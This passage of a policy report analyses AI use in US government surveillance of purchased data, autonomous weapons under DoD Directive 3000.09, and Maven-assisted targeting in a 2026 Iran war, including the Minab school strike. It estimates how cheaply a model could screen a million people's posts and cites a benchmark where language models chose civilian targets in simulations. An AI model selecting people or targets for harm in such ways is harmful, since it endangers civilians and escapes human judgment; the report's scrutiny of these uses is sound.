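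People who link their forum account to their real name are probably less careful than people with something to hide, so the results may overstate the danger to a cautious dissident. Errors also matter more at scale. If the agent did equally well on a million people, it would name about 670,000 correctly and 74,000 wrongly, and with more candidates to confuse it would probably do worse. (One member of the team works at Anthropic, which has an interest in the question.)

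The cost of reading may matter more than the ability to identify people. Suppose an agency wants to know which of a million Americans sympathise with a certain foreign movement, so it buys a month of their posts from a broker that copies them from public pages and open chat groups. If each person writes ten 20-word posts a day, that is 6,000 words per person in a 30-day month. An analyst reads 250 words a minute and costs $100 an hour, including overheads. A small commercial model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. A token is a piece of text, and four tokens make about three words. For each person, the model reads the posts and 1,000 tokens of instructions, then writes a 200-token reply.

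| | Analysts | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Material to read | 6 billion words | 9 billion tokens |
| Work | 400,000 hours, or 250 people for a year | 0.2 billion tokens written |
| Cost | $40 million | $10,000 |
| Cost per person read | $40 | 1 cent |

The model would still be far cheaper than the analysts if the assumptions were badly wrong. If people write half as much, both costs fall by about half. A model ten times as expensive would still cost only 1/400 as much as the analysts.

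The model's accuracy affects the total cost more than its price does. Suppose that 100 of the million people are sympathisers, and that the model classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 99 of the sympathisers and about 10,000 other people. Checking all of them by hand, at 24 minutes each, would cost about $400,000, forty times as much as the model. An agency in a hurry would be tempted to skip the checks, and then about 99 of every 100 people on its list would not be sympathisers.

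This example supports Amodei's claim fairly well. The rules above apply to the purchase and its purpose. They did not need to limit how many people an agency could read about, because the size of its staff already did. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of limit in *Chatrie*, where it repeated *Carpenter*'s point that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and that new technology should not take away the resulting privacy. But it has applied that reasoning only to location tracking, not to posts that anyone can read.

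### Whether the existing rules are enough

The government holds that its rules already cover these uses. ODNI states in its framework that existing law "protects privacy and civil liberties" and that the framework only adds clarity. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Axios that the dispute was "about personalities and politics much more than real policy disagreements". Using a model does not change what an analyst may lawfully look for, so if compiling a list of peaceful critics by hand violates the manual, compiling it with a model does too. Under the framework, agencies are also supposed to review new uses of bought data periodically, and running a language model on an old dataset ought to count as a new use.

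Supporters of bulk buying can add that foreign intelligence services and advertisers buy the same data. According to The Spokesman-Review, government task forces have warned for decades that American agencies would fall behind if they ignored open sources. A model could also protect privacy by removing the names of innocent people before any analyst saw the text.

These are good arguments for letting agencies buy some data, but weaker arguments that the present rules are enough. An advertiser may also know where someone prays, but only the government can arrest her or refuse her a security clearance. The ban on monitoring protected activity applies only when that is the sole purpose, so it would not stop a scan for foreign sympathisers, which would also have a counterintelligence purpose. Agencies need approval to buy the data, but the framework does not require the same approval for each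 new query of data they already hold, and periodic review could come months later. People whose posts the model misread would have no way of finding out.

### Defining "mass" and "surveillance"

A developer that wants to restrict this use has to describe it. Benjamin Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American law. The phrase might cover some plainly legal activities. The Pentagon can film everyone who walks up to its doors and compare their faces with images of known terrorists, and Wittes knows of no law against filming traffic from aircraft. The phrase might even cover a study of vaccination records, since that processes data about millions of people.

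Wittes considered a ban on surveillance that no statute authorises, which would allow Section 702 searches but not collection under Executive Order 12333. Anthropic reportedly drew a similar line in its talks. But Wittes thought this ban did not quite work, because FISA is mostly about communications and would leave out, for example, a giant database of medical records. He suggested instead banning the covert acquisition of bulk data on Americans, whether legal or not, and leaving the government free to analyse whatever it has lawfully acquired.

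That proposal would miss the purchase of data almost entirely, because an agency can buy a database without using AI. The agency uses AI afterwards to analyse the data, which Wittes would allow. A useful definition has to cover that analysis without also covering vaccination studies.

| What the contract bars | Scanning a million people's purchased posts for sympathisers | Studying vaccination rates in bulk records | Checking one suspect's purchased location history |
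|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful surveillance | Allowed if the purchase and purpose are lawful | Allowed | Allowed unless a court extends *Chatrie* |
| Covert bulk acquisition, as Wittes proposes | Allowed once the agency has the data | Allowed | Allowed |
| Any analysis of bulk data on Americans | Barred | Barred | Unclear |
| Using bulk data to single out Americans without specific facts about each | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

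The last wording works best because it depends on the output of the analysis. "Singling out" could mean producing a name, score, ranking or list of individuals. The ban would not cover a study that reports only totals. It also would not cover the cameras at the Pentagon's doors, as long as they flag only people whom officials already have specific reasons to look for.

A contract that restricts bulk analysis should define "bulk" with numbers, and it could borrow them from a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. The rule restricts sales of Americans' data to China and several other countries, and it treats data as bulk when it covers more than 1,000 devices for precise location, 10,000 people for health or financial records, or 100,000 people for most ordinary identifiers. The rule exempts the government's own business, but an official would find it awkward to argue that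 a dataset too large to sell to China is not bulk when an agency analyses it. The contract should count everyone whose data an agency analyses for the same purpose over a year. Otherwise an analyst could stay under the location threshold by running the model on 999 phones at a time.

Such a ban would have a real drawback. Agencies sometimes want to search bulk data because they do not know whom they are looking for, which is how the NSA justified its phone archive. That archive produced little, but searching by meaning with AI is much more effective than following chains of phone numbers, and it might find a plot that nothing else would. A developer could allow such searches under a court order for a particular investigation, which would restore the judicial review that agencies avoid by buying data.

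A developer cannot see how an agency uses its model on a closed network, so contract wording alone cannot reveal a breach. But the framework already requires agencies to document each sensitive purchase and to make their systems auditable where practicable. A contract could also require an agency to log every bulk dataset it gives the model and to let its inspector general compare that log with the purchase records. The developer would not need to see any classified data, but it would depend on the inspector general, whom a president can dismiss, to report a breach.

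## Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision

Anthropic's other restriction concerned fully autonomous weapons. No American statute, and no treaty the United States has joined, bans a weapon simply because it picks its own targets. The law of armed conflict limits how soldiers may use such a weapon. A Pentagon directive sets out how the department must design, test and approve it, but the Pentagon can rewrite that directive.

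### Duties that fall on the commander

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has the same general duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution under the law of armed conflict as any other commander. Distinction also prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. Precaution includes checking the target and choosing a weapon and a time of attack that spare civilians.

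The Pentagon's Law of War Manual assigns these duties to people, not machines. A commander who launches a self-directing weapon for an hour therefore has to judge in advance what it might do in that time. Software may be able to tell a tank from a bus, but someone has to weigh the value of destroying the tank against the lives of the people in the house next to it, and the law gives no formula for that. The judgment is fairly easy on the open sea. In a town, the commander would have to know where civilians will be or trust the weapon to hold its fire when they appear. The law thus rules out some uses of autonomous weapons without mentioning such weapons, but the military decides which uses, at least at first.

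Pentagon lawyers must also review each new weapon before the department buys it. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews, and although the United States never ratified it, the Pentagon has required its own since 1974. The lawyers mainly check whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can direct it at military targets, and whether a treaty bans it. An armed drone that recognises vehicles well would probably pass, so the outcome depends heavily on tests of how well it recognises them.

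The law is weakest at holding people responsible for mistakes. Soldiers commit a war crime if they deliberately kill civilians, but not if they make an honest and reasonable error. If an autonomous weapon passed its tests and then hit a school bus, prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) lists accountability among its concerns and considers the Pentagon's directive "an inadequate response" to them.

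### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American rule specific to these weapons. It classifies them by who selects the target, not by how advanced the software is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches its categories to more familiar phrases such as "human in the loop."

| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
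|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | An operator, though the weapon may find, track and home in on it | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous ("on the loop") | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision ("out of the loop") | The weapon | A drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar, then attacks it | Required, with a narrow exception for non-lethal uses |

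Whether a weapon is autonomous under the directive depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a specific group. A weapon ordered to attack the tank column on the operator's screen is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack any tank it finds is autonomous.

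Some weapons belong in more than one category. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, gives the example of a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, whose category depends on the mode its crew chooses. Tan (2026) still thinks the Pentagon's definitions need only an update, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

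The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not itself a weapon. Software that only proposes targets for a human to approve may therefore fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

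The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the different functions within a weapon.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this rule requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. The person does not have to approve each strike or control the weapon by hand. All the human judgment may come before launch, in the choice of place, time, target type and weapon.

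The legal site Lawfare explains that the directive bans no type of weapon but identifies those that need extra review. It also describes the common misreading of the directive as a ban. In the defence magazine War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive recalls that many people in the department thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups imagined a secret stockpile of killer robots.

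In June 2026 an unnamed Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may describe what the military has done so far, but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop. A supplier who relied on the official's description would expect a protection that the directive doesn't contain.

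### Tests, reviews and the waiver

The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and retest the weapon when its software changes. The people responsible for the weapon must be able to understand and audit its technology.

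But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum reliability thresholds. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, currently holds that post.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials at two stages.

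| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Tests, training and procedures have demonstrated it |
| Reliability | Plans for realistic testing exist | Testers have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
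| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds of system from these approvals:

- supervised weapons that defend a base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or mass attack
- supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
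- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that target equipment, such as incoming missiles. A gun that selected and shot people approaching a base would need both approvals.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approval reviews if there is an "urgent military need". The waiver covers only those reviews, so the requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment would still apply. But the armed service that wants the weapon would handle those requirements without the officials whose job is to question it.

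It is hard to tell what effect the reviews have had. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that no weapon had yet needed one. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria, or officials had waived the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of approved weapons would help an enemy prepare, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the reviews ever stop a weapon.

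### Who can change the directive

Deputy secretaries approved both the 2012 and the 2023 versions, and neither needed a vote in Congress. Lawmakers have instead required the Pentagon to report to them:

- within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons
- within 30 days of any waiver, with its rationale, its expected duration and a description of the weapon
- every year until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons

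Congress's most recent addition was a requirement that the Pentagon notify it of waivers. The text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, lets the Pentagon put details in a classified annex. The Pentagon sends notices of changes and waivers after making them, so Congress could learn of a waiver when the weapon was already in use. Congress could then hold hearings or cut off funding, but a committee that had read about the weapon in a classified annex could not easily explain its objection to the public.

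On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

The memorandum also orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as ordering an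 end to contracts with companies that want to limit government use. That reading may be too broad where a restriction is only contractual, since Anthropic's terms did not let it switch anything off. A supplier that imposed such a restriction would still risk losing its contracts.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn against a hasty rewrite that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his concern that an accident could lead allies to withdraw access to bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this could fool a badly tested weapon into causing such an accident.

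### A drone swarm and a column of vehicles

Suppose an American commander wants to destroy the armoured vehicles of an enemy battalion that is retreating through an area five kilometres by four. She sends 100 armed drones to destroy any armoured vehicle they find there in the next 40 minutes. The enemy is jamming radio links, so she can't contact the drones after launch. An AI model on board identifies the vehicles, divides them among the drones and orders the strikes.

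The swarm is an autonomous weapon under the directive, because the commander has chosen a class of target and an area instead of a specific group. The defensive exemptions don't apply because the swarm attacks, so senior officials must have approved it before development and again before fielding. They would have checked that the drones stay within the area and stop after 40 minutes. A drone that could not keep to those limits would have to break off its attack, because the jamming would prevent it from asking the commander for instructions.

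The commander must still follow the law of armed conflict. She needs good reason to believe that few civilians are in the area, and she should shorten the mission if a road through it is likely to fill with refugees. Her decisions about the area, time and target type can satisfy the directive's requirement for human judgment. If they do, the swarm can lawfully destroy 30 vehicles and kill their crews without anyone approving the individual strikes.

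Sending the same swarm into a city, or after supply trucks, could differ enough from the approved use to need new reviews. A swarm with no autonomous mode would count as semi-autonomous, and need no senior review, if the commander instead picked out one column on a video feed and sent the drones after only those vehicles.

Anthropic's restriction depends on what Claude does in the swarm, as well as on how much freedom the weapon has.

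| How the swarm works | Under the directive | Under Anthropic's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks each vehicle and Claude guides a drone to it | No senior review | Probably allowed |
| Claude picks the vehicles and orders strikes while an operator watches and can stop them | Senior reviews | Unclear, since the weapon selects targets but a person supervises it |
| Claude picks the vehicles and orders strikes with no link to an operator | Senior reviews | Barred |
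| Claude plans the search routes, and another company's software picks the vehicles and strikes | Senior reviews | Unclear, since the weapon is fully autonomous but Claude does not choose the targets |

The directive allows all four versions once the necessary officials have approved them, while Anthropic's restriction bars at least one outright. So on weapons, the company's restriction forbids something that the public rules permit. It also has no built-in waiver. A deputy secretary can waive the directive's reviews in a day, but an exception to Anthropic's restriction would need the company's consent, which is the arrangement Michael objected to.

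But the restriction covers only Claude. Most drones would probably use smaller recognition software, which is faster and fits on a cheap onboard chip, and the Pentagon could buy it from a supplier with no such terms. Anthropic would also be unlikely to discover a breach, because it can't see how the department uses its models. An outside investigator who found a drone's wreckage could not easily tell which model had chosen the target or whether anyone had approved the strike.

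### Whether current models are reliable enough

Amodei based his case for the restriction on reliability. He wrote in February 2026 that frontier AI systems, meaning the most advanced general models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though he accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". His judgment deserves weight because his company knows how its models fail, but it is not a test result, and it is now most of a year old and may be out of date.

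Little evidence has been published. In April the Congressional Research Service reported that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so there is no public record of how one performs in the field. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of the legal and moral risks of letting language models make military decisions, found that models sometimes chose civilian targets in simulated conflicts. It tested strategic choices in a text-based game, using models that newer ones have since replaced. The benchmark is a reason to distrust a general model that decides what to attack, but it is weak evidence of how well software recognises a tank on video.

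Even accurate software can attack many civilian vehicles by mistake when a swarm uses it. Suppose 60 civilian vehicles are also in the commander's area, and the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 2 percent of looks. If the drones look at each vehicle once, they will attack about one civilian vehicle on average (60 × 0.02 = 1.2). But a hundred drones crossing the same ground might look at each vehicle ten times, and one mistake is enough to cause a strike. If the looks are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per vehicle is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, so the drones would attack about 11 civilian vehicles on average.

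The true number would probably be between one and 11. The drones share the same software, so if it correctly recognises a farm truck once, it will usually do so again. Requiring several drones to agree before a strike would remove many random errors, but not shared ones, such as mistaking a truck loaded with pipes for a rocket launcher.

Testing can measure such errors, but it takes time. To show with 95 percent confidence that software makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand looks, testers need about 3,000 consecutive looks without a mistake. They would have to repeat much of this work whenever the model changed, the landscape was different, or the enemy learned to disguise its vehicles. Trump's memorandum meanwhile directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly. The office that evaluates such testing may also shrink, since the Pentagon's latest budget request cuts its funding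 by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

A large language model might also fail the directive's standards. The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, but government lawyers told Judge Lin that Claude was a "black box" like every other AI model. If reviewers took the requirement literally, they could keep Claude out of the swarm regardless of Anthropic's policy. They could also decide that extensive test results satisfied the requirement.

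### The military case for autonomy

The strongest military argument for these weapons is that jamming the radio link makes a remotely piloted drone useless, while a drone that can finish its mission alone keeps working. The former official writing in War on the Rocks considers this one of the main lessons of the war in Ukraine. Another argument is speed, because a crew facing dozens of incoming missiles can't approve each interception.

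Supporters also argue that autonomy could protect civilians. The US government argued in a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of these weapons that automated targeting can hit military objects more accurately and with less collateral damage. Soldiers also make mistakes, often because they are tired or afraid, so the software's errors should be compared with theirs. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy must also consider what adversaries will bring to the battlefield.

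These arguments support different degrees of autonomy. A drone can overcome jamming by homing in on a target that an operator chose before the link failed, and the directive treats this as semi-autonomous. Full autonomy is necessary only if the operator can't find the target before launch, as in the commander's search for scattered vehicles. Missile defence needs speed, but the directive already exempts supervised missile defence from senior review. A supplier could copy that exemption into its own terms, since a flat ban on autonomous weapons might stop a model from helping to shoot down missiles, which few people object to.

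The Pentagon expects to use many more of these systems. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo issued two months later set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The 2023 directive requires combatant commanders to get specific approval before using autonomous weapons outside the exemptions, and that rule would also bind the new commander if it survives the rewrite.

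### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The Congressional Research Service counted about 30 countries and 165 organisations that had called for a ban, but the United States opposes one. The talks proceed by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

Vague language has also slowed them. Many governments want to require "meaningful human control", and an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock. It proposes "mindful" instead, to emphasize deliberate human judgment. Part of the disagreement is about why a human should be involved. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) lists several purposes, including safety, responsibility and human dignity, and argues that each leads to a different view of where in an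 attack the judgment belongs. Better software could satisfy someone who cares only about safety, but not someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person.

In 2023 governments asked a group of experts to formulate the elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The United States generally prefers nonbinding commitments. In November 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it a year later.

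Even if countries agree on a text, it might not change what "any lawful use" means in an American contract. A nonbinding agreement would add to policy but not to law, and a treaty would bind the United States only if it joined. For now, a supplier that wants a rule stricter than the directive has to write it into the contract or persuade Congress to pass one.

### Whether policy is enough

The Pentagon says its rules already keep people responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS put that responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command", not on the software. Commanders also have practical reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, which can kill their own troops or miss the enemy. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to put reliability first. The directive partly supports this view,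 since it requires more testing and more attention from senior officials than a private usage policy does.

Critics can reply that the Pentagon writes the rule for weapons it uses itself. It decides what judgment is "appropriate", how many errors are acceptable, when to waive the reviews and how much to tell the public. Its leaders can change all of this during a war, when they have the strongest reasons to loosen it. Trusting professional officers is a reasonable answer to concerns about ordinary carelessness, but a weaker one if a secretary orders those officers to move faster. Horowitz himself said Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of humans in decisions about force into law.

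In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted an annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into statute. Liang reports that the draft would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way for operators to stop an attack and keep records of how they selected targets. The House version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its own directive. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

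The Senate Armed Services Committee supported wider use of these weapons. According to Liang, its bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of them, and in its summary the committee mentions permission for a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

If Congress enacted the Senate text, an any-lawful-use clause would include those requirements, and the Pentagon could waive them only as the statute allowed. The commander's swarm might then need a different design, because jamming would make it hard to supervise or stop the drones.

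Without such a law, a supplier could copy the 2023 directive into its contract, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to the directive. A clause that fixed the 2023 text would still require the tests and senior reviews if the Pentagon rewrote the directive. It would also allow the swarm once the senior officials had approved it, so a supplier that didn't want its model to choose the targets would need to forbid that use explicitly.

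## AI that proposes targets for a human to approve: Maven in the Iran war

The American military uses AI to suggest targets that a person then approves. Its main tool for this is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. American forces relied on Maven in the war that the United States and Israel started against Iran on February 28, 2026. That day a missile strike on a primary school in the southern town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible.

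### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. Palantir has since turned it into a system for planning whole strikes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it works, partly from a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.
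2. It lists possible targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
3. It finds the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a weapon and a direction of attack.
4. An officer reviews the proposal and approves or rejects it.
5. After a strike, it processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this work. People start checking fixed sites, such as naval bases, long before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the military has compiled over decades and its lawyers examine. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for image-recognition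 software to compare old and new satellite pictures.

Accounts of Claude's part in this differ. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare writes that commanders use Maven and Claude together to generate and rank target lists. The war began a day after President Trump's order to drop Anthropic, during the six-month phase-out.

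Even the largest of these roles falls outside both the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 and Anthropic's restriction on weapons, because an officer approves each target.

### One target every 86 seconds

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

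These figures do not show how long anyone looked at each target, because many people work at once and staff had prepared part of the list years earlier. In ten-hour shifts, 50 reviewers could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, while ten could spend only six minutes. The pace is more worrying later in a war, once the prepared list runs out and staff have to find and check new targets within hours. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington by July that the list was mostly exhausted.

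### What happened in Minab

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. Other counts range up to about 175. The mission's finding agrees with the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry, whose conclusion Reuters reported within a week of the strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In May, Cooper said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). President Trump still disputed this in June, saying "I don't think it was us" and adding that he had not read the Pentagon's report (95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026, an Associated Press story).

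The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images from a *Washington Post* analysis, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. The school may still have had ties to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, but such ties alone would not make it a military target.

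Officials told the *New York Times* in March that the error was probably human and unlikely to be the result of new technology. Albergotti's sources went further, arguing that software would probably have avoided it because an internet search could have turned up the school. But neither report rules out a role for Maven. In October, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the recommended first-day targets. The same sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report.

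These accounts are mostly consistent. People failed to update a record, the software turned the record into a recommendation, and other people approved it. The Decoder adds that the military missed a note saying the site was a school, and describes flaws in an ageing target database that the Defense Intelligence Agency has been slow to replace. If that is right, the government had the information, but it did not reach the officers who needed it.

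Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The denial may be accurate in that Maven correctly processed a wrong record, but it leaves open whether a system that recommends targets should warn its users that a record is ten years old.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26. Democratic senators had asked for them in July, and Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November 3 midterm elections. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings, according to Amnesty International USA. Until he does, the most detailed claims about Maven rest on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government can say whether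 Claude handled any document about the school.

### Whether the strike was lawful

A school is a civilian object unless the enemy is using it for military purposes. Commanders must take feasible precautions but may rely on the information reasonably available to them, so the legal question in Minab is how much checking was feasible.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The strongest support for that view is that the site was a fixed target. A crew that finds a mobile missile launcher may have minutes before it moves, but planners could have studied this building for years, and comparing two satellite pictures would have been easy. A defender could reply that the officers had thousands of sites to review and no reason to doubt an official record. That might excuse the officer who approved the strike, but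 it is a weaker defence for the department that kept the records and decided how many people would check them.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but published accounts differ on which one. EconoTimes quotes the mission as citing an attack directed at a civilian object, while Shalev quotes it as citing an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that does not properly distinguish civilian from military targets. Either crime would require more than an honest and reasonable mistake. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and the mission worked without the Pentagon's records. It wrote to Washington three times and received no answer.

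That leaves the military to investigate itself. Its formal investigation began in March, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who fired. Analysts almost always carry out a separate review of all the satellite images and other intelligence straight after such a strike, but a CNN report carried by KEYT says this review had still not begun in early July.

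### The people whose job was to prevent it

After earlier mistakes, the Pentagon had built a programme to reduce civilian deaths. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it, some of them inside the regional commands. They were supposed to map where civilians were before an attack and find out afterwards what had gone wrong. Congress had required the Pentagon to have an office for this work.

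NPR (2026) reported that Hegseth cut that office by about 90 percent soon after becoming defense secretary and fired many military lawyers. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike, and the report linked this to the cuts. A specialist's job would have included looking for a playground, though we can't be sure they would have noticed this one.

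In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the measures Congress required, as The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) describes. Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General's Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026) treats the report as proof that the department broke the law. American forces still went on choosing targets with the same software. Under an any-lawful-use clause, a supplier could hardly have argued that the Pentagon's shortage of specialists made each strike unlawful.

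The Pentagon is partly using AI to fill the gap. The Intercept (2026) reports that the civilian-protection centre lost its database of past harm and is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures since Minab and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI for verification could be an improvement, since software can compare every target with a public map and flag schools and hospitals for a person to examine.

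### How far people defer to the machine

A human decision protects civilians only if the person sometimes disagrees with the software. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking "automation bias". In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight a computer aid that was usually but not always right (*Does automation bias decision-making?*). Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events it failed to mention and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

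Training may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew the most did not. Neither experiment involved officers in a war, who are better trained than most volunteers but also under more pressure.

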